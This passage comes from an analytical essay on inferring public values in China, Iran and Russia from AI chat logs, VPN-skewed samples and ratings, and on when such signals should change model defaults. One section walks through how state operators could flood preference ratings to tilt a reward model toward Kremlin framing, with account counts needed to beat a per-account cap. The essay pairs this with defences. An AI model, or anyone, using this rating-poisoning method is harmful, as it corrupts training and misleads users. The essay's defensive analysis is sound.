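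Reweighting gives those 40 people more weight but doesn't correct for their curiosity. If the other three rows are correct, true support in the country is 52%, and the reweighted estimate of 63% is 11 points too high. Adding occupation or income to the weights would help only to the extent that they predict curiosity.

A study of students in Beijing shows how large such differences can be. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities, 331 of whom already used circumvention tools. In April 2017, these existing users scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher than a control group on an index of scepticism about the Chinese government. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average existing user was more sceptical than roughly nine in ten control students. Weighting by age, education and city would have removed almost none of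 that gap, because the students were all about the same age, lived in the same city and were studying for the same level of degree. The existing users also came from richer and better-connected families, so adding family background might have removed some of it.

GAMAAN's survey may have the same weakness. To check for it, Maleki repeated questions from the World Values Survey, which had interviewed Iranians face to face in 2020. In both surveys, about 78% considered work very important. But 69.4% of the face-to-face respondents called religion very important, compared with 22.2% of the weighted VPN sample.

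Fear could explain much of that 47-point gap, because telling a stranger at the door that religion doesn't matter is risky in Iran. *VPN Sampling*, a methods paper from GAMAAN, argues more generally that conventional surveys in authoritarian countries can be wrong by up to 50 points on sensitive questions, whereas weighting can greatly reduce the errors of a large and diverse online sample. But secular people may also be keener to get past the blocks, and no number of respondents would correct for that. Opinions may also have changed in the six years between the surveys, which included mass protests and a war. The surveys' agreement about work doesn't show which explanation is right, because attitudes to work probably have little to do with who uses a VPN.

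### Adding false users and concealed views

The example so far assumes that the 80% is accurate for the visible users, but some false users will have gone undetected and some real people will have hidden their views. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) had a similar problem when estimating poverty rates from surveys with missing and inaccurate answers. They set an upper limit on how many people the data put in the wrong category, then widened the range of their estimates to allow for those errors.

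If at most 10% of the visible answers are wrong for either reason, true support among the visible users could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The 10% limit is modest, since some list experiments have found more than 20 percentage points of concealment on questions about leaders.

| Visible share of the population | Range if the 80% is accurate | Range if up to 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
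| 3% (low estimate of VPN use in China) | 2.4–99.4% | 2.1–99.7% |
| 12.6% (Iranians who use any AI) | 10.1–97.5% | 8.8–98.7% |
| 57.3% (Iranians over 15 who use a VPN) | 45.8–88.5% | 40.1–94.3% |
| 74.4% (Iranian internet users who use a VPN) | 59.5–85.1% | 52.1–92.6% |

In the bottom row, the company could still barely claim a majority, but it couldn't if 13 in every 100 answers might be wrong. The allowance for wrong answers could be smaller if fear distorts answers in only one direction. Iranian law favours sons, so few people would pretend to support equality out of fear, and false users might be the only reason to lower the 80%.

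In the top row the allowance hardly matters, because the range was already useless. It matters much more once the company uses reweighting to fill in the missing people. If the company assumes that support among them is within 20 points of the reweighted 63%, support in China would lie between 44% and 83%. But the 63% comes from the same visible answers, so it could also be wrong by 10 points, which widens the range to between 34% and 93%. To claim a majority, the company would need evidence that support among the missing people was within about three points of the reweighted figure.

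The 20 points are also a guess. Manski points out that data can't refute an assumption about people who aren't in them, and that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The company should publish the range with and without the assumption, so that readers who reject it can still use the range that doesn't depend on it.

### Access can also change people

Visible users may think differently from other people because of what they have read since getting past the blocks. Chen and Yang tested this with the students who didn't already use circumvention tools. They gave a random two-thirds of these students a free 18-month subscription to one, worth $25 a month. They also sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites for four months. The later newsletters included quizzes that paid $2.50 for correct answers, which were on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

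Only 55% of the students who received access without the newsletters activated it, while 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated theirs. Students with access alone spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Many used Google, YouTube and entertainment sites instead.

The newsletters and quizzes raised the activation rate to 68%, and students kept reading the *New York Times* after the payments stopped. By the end, they rated their trust in China's central government 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than students who hadn't read such news. They also expected slower economic growth and were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to apply to graduate schools abroad. They were no more likely to report taking part in protests.

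Access alone had only a small effect, but access and encouragement together produced a change equal to about 70% of the gap in political attitudes between the control group and the existing users. Much of the difference between people who have VPNs and people who don't could therefore come from what VPN users read after getting one. The students probably hadn't just become franker, because a list experiment before the study began had found almost no concealment of distrust in the central government. But they were mostly from an elite and unusually liberal university, and Chen and Yang warn against applying the size of the effect to other Chinese people.

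Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a chatbot. A chatbot might change people's views more than a VPN alone, because it can mention censored facts without the user having to find a newspaper that reports them. If 65% of visible users favoured equal inheritance before they got access and 80% do now, the 80% figure accurately describes their current views but is a poor guide to the views of similar people still behind the firewall. It may suggest what some of those people would think if they could read the same things.

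#### When a block brings in new people

Chen and Yang also cite Hobbs and Roberts, who studied China's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell by only about half, because the rest had found a way around the block. VPN Express, an iPhone app, rose in one day from the 1,229th most downloaded app in China to the sixth.

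Many of these people then tried other blocked sites. Those who joined Twitter that day were more typical of the Chinese public than its earlier users in China. Of the new users, 80% had set their account to Chinese, compared with 39% of earlier users, and only half as many lived in Beijing or Shanghai. They mostly followed entertainers and athletes. At first they rarely mentioned politics in Hong Kong, but by their second day they did so about as often as earlier users. Blocked Wikipedia pages about Chinese leaders and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown also drew many more readers.

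The block therefore brought in new kinds of people and changed what some of them paid attention to. Crises can have the same effect. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) covers the start of the pandemic. The Economist's *Covid-19 inspired people to circumvent censorship in China* reports that VPN downloads jumped when Wuhan went into lockdown in January 2020.

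### Checking the estimate

#### Against a probability survey

A survey that selects people at random can reach those who have never used a VPN. Gallup (2025) completed 1,007 telephone interviews in Iran in 2024, about 70% of them on landlines. A company could pay to add its inheritance question to such a survey. If 60% of respondents agreed, that would support the reweighted estimate of 63% much better than any further analysis of the logs would.

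Surveys of this kind work best on questions that people can answer safely. GAMAAN argues that telephone and face-to-face interviews can't give valid results in Iran because people fear the state. That is plausible for questions about religion or the Supreme Leader, but less so for questions about health or work. A survey would benefit from including some harmless questions that the company can also answer from its logs. If the survey and log results differ even on those, the users are probably unusual in ways that weighting hasn't corrected.

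Researchers can also survey the missing people. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) combine Manski's limits with a follow-up of a random sample of people who didn't respond the first time. In the Chinese case, suppose a pollster contacts a random sample of the missing 97%, 60% of the sample answers, and half of those who answer favour equal inheritance. The range for the whole population narrows from 2.4–99.4% to about 32–70%. This requires no assumption about the people who still refuse, but it does assume honest answers and leaves out sampling error.

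#### When people suddenly arrive or leave

When a government blocks an app or shuts down the internet, the company may gain users it normally lacks or lose some it normally has. Suppose the company has 100,000 Chinese users, 80% of whom favour equal inheritance, and a new block on a popular app leads another 50,000 people to start using VPNs and then its assistant. If overall support falls to 73%, about 60% of the newcomers must favour equal inheritance. The newcomers were still willing to get around a block, but they are probably more representative of the public than the earlier users were.

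The company should measure the newcomers' views in their first few days, before access can change them, and check that the earlier users' answers haven't changed. The event may alter opinions, especially if it is a war or a massacre, so this check works better for views on inheritance than for trust in the government.

#### Against a domestic service

Suppose 70% of Doubao's users, who are about 27% of China's population, also favoured equal inheritance. Even if no one used both services, the combined data would put national support between 21% and 91%. The agreement narrows the range only modestly, but it makes the low end much harder to believe, because support would have to drop sharply among people who use neither service.

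The data from both services may still be biased in the same way. Neither service has data from people who don't use AI, many of whom are old or live in villages, where sons may be more likely to inherit. The two models may also have nudged their users towards the same view.

These checks are most convincing when their weaknesses differ. Fear can distort the answers to a telephone survey, but the survey reaches people without VPNs. A foreign service's log misses those people but is less affected by fear. If the two agree on inheritance, both could be badly wrong only if fear and selection had shifted their figures in the same direction and by about the same amount. If they disagree, as on religion in Iran, the company should publish both figures instead of averaging them.

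### How strong a claim the evidence allows

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some people here want this | A few clear statements from people who are very likely ordinary users in the country |
| Most of our users here want this | Equal weight for each person, and an allowance for false users, concealment and people who left no rating |
| Most people like our users want this | Reweighting, plus evidence that similar people without access agree, such as newcomers after a block |
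| Most people here prefer this answer | A range that stays above 50%, or a survey on a question that people can answer safely, backed by a second source |
| Most people here value this | All the evidence for a majority preference, plus reasons in people's own words and similar choices in different situations |

Readers can easily miss the jump from "our users" to "people like our users", because reweighted results often appear under a heading such as "Iranians think". Only the two weakest claims are about people the company can observe.

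To support the last claim, the company needs more evidence than a majority for one answer. People might favour equal inheritance because they think daughters deserve it, because it prevents family quarrels or because it is already the law. If most people also chose equality when it meant dividing a family farm or leaving a son without a house, that would be much better evidence that they value it.

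In the Chinese example, the company could make the first two claims, and perhaps the third. The claim "Some people here want this" doesn't depend on guesses about people missing from the data, though it may sound too weak to publish. If the visible users were 3% of China's population, the lower limit of 2.4% would be about 34 million people.

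## Whether these signals should change how a model behaves

How much evidence a company needs before changing a model depends on what it wants to change and how much harm a mistake would do. The weakest conclusion it can draw from its logs is that some people in Iran want something, but that can be enough to justify a small change. If thirty people complain that ChatGPT uses the wrong Persian word for "heir", and the word is wrong, OpenAI should fix it whatever the rest of the country thinks. Complaints from the same thirty people wouldn't be enough to justify changing what ChatGPT says about whether daughters should inherit equally.

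### What the companies already do with chats and ratings

Conversations from these countries may already be changing models. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing Claude users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether the company could train on their chats. The 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* ties training to a setting called Keep Activity.

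| Company | When it may train on consumer chats | If the user says no | What happens when the user sends feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | New chats stay out of training | It may train on the whole conversation anyway |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it, and it then keeps chats for five years | It keeps chats for 30 days | It keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
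| Google | While Keep Activity is on, and it keeps chats that humans have reviewed for up to three years | It keeps chats for 72 hours | It also collects the last 24 hours of chats and may use them to improve its models |

Users can also keep a conversation out of training by choosing a temporary or incognito chat. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company may still train its safety systems on conversations it flags for safety review, whatever the user chose. A state-linked operator's chats could therefore help Anthropic detect other such operators.

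None of the companies says in these policies whether it removes traffic from unsupported regions before training. A company could drop accounts it knows are in Iran, but it would miss users whose VPNs it hasn't detected, so some of their conversations and ratings probably reach the training data.

People who use a model through a reseller may have less influence on it. OpenAI doesn't train on API requests by default, so customers whose reseller uses the API normally have no effect on its models. If a reseller splits one ChatGPT subscription among several people, they share a single setting for whether their chats are used for training, and the reseller may choose it.

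### Repairing clumsy Persian and needless refusals

A few complaints are enough to justify fixing a model's bad Persian, because native readers can check each one against the text. The people who complained don't have to be typical, or even live in Iran, since a wrong legal term also misleads a reader in Los Angeles. If the native readers approve a bad correction, the company can reverse it when new complaints arrive.

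A company needs another check before removing a refusal, because some people want refusals removed for bad reasons. The Chinese police user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign presumably thought its refusal was needless too. A company can test a refusal as researchers tested Kimi, by changing the country in the request. If the assistant helps with a petition in Toronto but not in Chengdu, the refusal is probably needless. The assistant should refuse to help with a smear campaign in either city.

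If the change makes the assistant too willing to comply, it could help an operator harass a dissident, so the company should check before release that the model still refuses the requests it is meant to refuse. Writing a petition in Chengdu may also put the user at risk, but an assistant can usually deal with that by warning them.

### Warning people at risk

A company doesn't need to know how many users want a warning before adding one, because someone who isn't warned could spend years in prison. Suppose 10,000 people in Iran ask an assistant to help them send a video to a channel on the intelligence ministry's list of hostile media. If each spends ten seconds reading a warning, that adds up to about 28 hours, far less than the five-year prison sentence the warning might spare one of them. The most important evidence is the text of the law and a lawyer's opinion of how courts apply it.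 The company can also use logs to confirm that people ask for this kind of help and that the assistant doesn't mention the danger.

Ratings are a poor guide to whether a model should keep giving a warning. People may give it a thumbs-down because it is unwelcome or repetitive, even if reading it made them safer.

But warnings can also do harm. If an assistant wrongly says that a VPN is safe, someone could be arrested for relying on it. If warnings appear too often, they could frighten people away from lawful questions, much as a reminder of surveillance made people in Kazakhstan less willing to answer a survey. A warning that a user is about to commit a crime also stays in their chat history, where police who seize the phone could use it to show that the user knew the act was illegal. People who know the country should therefore review the wording, and the company should update it quickly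 when the law changes.

### Adjusting tone and custom

Persian has a formal and an informal word for "you", and an assistant has to pick one. If most Persian-speaking users prefer the formal word, counting each person once, the company developing the assistant can reasonably make it the default. The company doesn't need to estimate what all Iranians prefer, because a mistake would mostly annoy people, and anyone can ask for the other word. It should still check that users in different countries agree. For example, a change to the Russian version based on users in Moscow would also affect Russian speakers in Kazakhstan.

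Sometimes the company won't know which custom people prefer. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) asked survey participants what an AI should do when it is unsure how to depict part of a culture. They could choose a disclaimer, several versions to pick from, or a refusal. Offering several versions seems the best choice for countries where most people are missing from the data, because the company doesn't have to guess what they would like.

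Some customs involve a moral choice. Wishing a user a happy Nowruz, the Persian new year, is only a courtesy, but advising a woman to get her father's permission before accepting a job takes a position on who should decide, even if the assistant presents it as good manners. If a change would alter the advice people get, the company should hold that change to the stricter standard for moral questions.

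### Setting defaults on moral and political questions

A model's default answers on inheritance, Taiwan or the war in Ukraine reach everyone who doesn't ask for a particular point of view, and mistakes in them can reinforce themselves. If ratings lead an assistant to present sons inheriting twice as much as daughters as the natural arrangement, some users may come to accept it and approve of later answers that repeat it. The company could then take their approval as proof that the first answer was right.

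Logs alone shouldn't determine a model's defaults, even if they showed a clear majority view. Ratings don't change facts, so a model should say that Taiwan elects its own government no matter how many users dislike that answer. On moral questions, a majority may favour something that harms a minority, and people may have formed their opinions without access to facts that their government censors.

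Before changing such a default, a company should at least ask people directly, including those who don't use the assistant and those the answer affects most, such as daughters in the inheritance case. It should also have a reason for the change that it can defend in public. Even then, it would often do better to describe the main positions and let users ask for the one they want.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used a public consultation to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely OpenAI is to change it in response to public input. The company adopted some proposals from the consultation, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible.

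### Arguments for using the signals

People whom a model affects have some claim to influence how it behaves. The person in Shiraz may help decide what happens to the family home after reading ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI accepts that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and in Anthropic's survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But a thumbs-down is a poor way of hearing people, because those who press it don't know what they are influencing and can't explain, for example, that they objected only to the grammar. It also leaves out people who are affected without using the assistant, such as a sister whose brother asks how to keep the house for himself.

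Ignoring these users also leaves other people's values as the default. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's consultation lived in the United States, and most ratings presumably come from countries where the companies allow their products. This is a good reason to look for evidence from China, Russia and Iran, but it doesn't show that every existing default was imposed from abroad. Anthropic says it based some of Claude's principles on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Iran and the government that then represented China voted for the declaration in 1948, although the Soviet Union abstained. A principle can be right even if people in another country wrote it down first.

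The third argument is that a developer who ignores what people in these countries write may end up relying on official accounts of their values, such as the list of "core socialist values" that Chinese AI services must uphold. A frank message from someone in Wuhan about caring for her parents-in-law is surely better evidence of what she values. But the developer could also commission surveys, interview people or consult researchers who know the country. And unlike official statements, messages in a log don't come with a known author. They may come from an operator or from someone too frightened to be frank.

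### Arguments against using them

One objection is that users asked for help with a letter or a family quarrel and didn't agree to represent a nation. This objection is strong when a company wants to publish what "Iranians think" or change a model's moral defaults based on their chats. It is much weaker when the company wants to fix errors. A publisher can correct a wrong word in a dictionary even if the reader who reported it doesn't represent other readers.

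Learning from user feedback may also favor the people who give it at the expense of those who don't. If programmers in Hangzhou produce most of the Chinese feedback, a model that learns from it may suit them better and suit farmers in Henan worse. But excluding the programmers' feedback would still leave the farmers unrepresented, and it would give more weight to users in other countries, who may be even less like the farmers.

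Suppose 70% of Iranians prefer the formal "you", compared with 55% of the Iranians in the data and 35% of Persian speakers abroad. A company that used the Iranian data would underestimate the preference but choose the right default, while one that relied on Persian speakers abroad would choose the wrong one. The case for using the Iranian data therefore depends on those users being closer to the Iranian public than the substitute group is. That may not be true on religion, since Iranians who get past the blocks could be so secular that believers in Turkey would be a better guide. A company that has a figure labelled "Iran" may also be less likely to look for the people missing from it.

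### How a state could flood the ratings

A government could try to change a model's answers by having its operators rate them. The operators in OpenAI's reports mostly used ChatGPT to produce text, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose an assistant shows Russian-speaking users two answers about the war in Ukraine. Answer A calls it an invasion, and answer B uses the Kremlin's term, "special military operation". Of 10,000 ordinary users who each choose once, 7,000 prefer A.

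Then 200 operator accounts choose B 50 times each, adding another 10,000 choices. The last column shows how far A would lead B, under the Bradley–Terry formula, in a reward model trained only on these choices. A negative number means training would favour B.

| Situation | Choices for A | Choices for B | Share for A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only | 7,000 | 3,000 | 70% | 0.85 |
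| 200 operator accounts, 50 choices each | 7,000 | 13,000 | 35% | −0.62 |
| The same accounts, capped at one choice each | 7,000 | 3,200 | 69% | 0.78 |
| 10,000 operator accounts, capped at one choice each | 7,000 | 13,000 | 35% | −0.62 |

A cap of one choice per account almost cancels the first attack, but it doesn't stop operators who open enough accounts. Under the cap, 4,001 extra accounts would give B a majority. An organised group could plausibly open that many, since the proxy network Anthropic found had several times as many. An attacker would need far fewer accounts in a language with few users. If only 100 people had compared two answers in Uyghur and 70 preferred A, 41 extra accounts would give B a majority.

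The cap also requires the company to know which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback before using it, which protects users. Anthropic would have to apply the cap before that step or replace each ID with a random code.

Identity checks would make extra accounts harder to open, but they would deter ordinary users in Iran more than they would deter a government, which can issue its operators real passports.

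A better defence is to stop users from choosing which answers to rate. The company could invite ratings from a random sample of accounts that existed before the test and ignore all other ratings on the subject. Operators could still use any older accounts they had, but new ones wouldn't count. For political answers, the company could also use ratings only to decide what its staff should review. Mass thumbs-downs would then waste the reviewers' time without changing the answer.

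The risk of flooding is a strong reason not to train directly on political ratings. Developers still have reason to listen to these users, because government-influenced training text can also slant a model's answers, and complaints from ordinary users could help developers notice the slant.

### Using logs to find questions for people to answer

A company can also use logs only to decide what to ask people. If many Persian-speaking users complain about answers on inheritance, the company could write several better answers and show them to people who have agreed to take part. It would tell them that their choices may affect how the assistant responds, and explain who will see what they write. Participants could give reasons, reject all the answers or raise a problem the company had missed.

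This approach solves several problems with using logs to decide the matter. Participants know what they are influencing and can include people who have never used the assistant, and operators can't join simply by opening accounts. It is slower and more expensive, though, and people who know that their answers matter may exaggerate. Fear also remains a problem, because even with a good consent form, a company can't safely ask strangers in Iran whether religious law should govern inheritance.

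For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in December 2025 what they hoped AI would do for them. Many began by talking about productivity, but when asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. A usage log would have shown only that they wanted help with emails. Anthropic gives a similar reason for running interviews, saying that "we need to ask people directly".

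Interviews can also help a company interpret its logs. Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. People in a repressive country should be able to refuse this and still be interviewed, because a record linking their stated opinions to their behaviour would be especially dangerous if it leaked.

#### Who the consultations reached

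In OpenAI's 2025 consultation, about 1,000 people each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These results can't settle political defaults for China, Russia or Iran, because the participants lived in only 19 countries and had to read English. The appendix includes all three in a list of 42 places, but these are probably participants' places of origin, since the list is too long to show where they lived.

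OpenAI recognises that it inferred general rules from people's reactions to particular answers. It writes that finding out whether they wanted a proposed change would require asking them again, and it didn't check the final proposals with them. The gap between the rules and what people wanted would be much wider if a company inferred rules from unexplained thumbs-downs.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* are online discussions meant to guide AI development and policy. Each wave has about 1,000 participants from 50 to 70 countries. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, calculated that after reweighting by country, gender and age, an average wave is only about as precise as a random sample of 189 people. Reweighting also can't supply the opinions of groups with no participants. The paper doesn't say whether anyone from China, Russia or Iran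 took part. Even a sample of 1,000 that perfectly matched the world's population would include only about 18 people in Russia and 11 in Iran, too few to set a model's default behavior for either country.

Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. It told them beforehand that it would use their answers for research, and it says the results inform how it builds Claude. The company invited everyone with a Claude account, so people in China, Russia or Iran could take part only if they had got around its ban on use there.

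Only 7% of participants from East Asia worried about surveillance and privacy, the lowest share of any region. Most of them presumably lived in places where Anthropic offers Claude, such as Japan and South Korea, so the figure is poor evidence that people in mainland China don't worry about surveillance.

Researchers can reach people in China without relying on a foreign AI assistant's user accounts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including at least 2,000 in China, about how governments should regulate AI. It recruited them through online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. A developer could use such a panel to ask which of two answers about caring for parents is more helpful. The panel would miss people who aren't online, and it would be much less reliable on questions about the Communist Party. The survey didn't cover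 Russia or Iran.

A company could ask people in Iran harmless questions by telephone and discuss riskier ones with recent emigrants, as long as it presents the emigrants' answers as the views of emigrants. If it can't safely ask a question inside the country, it should admit that it has no good evidence from there and not use ratings instead.
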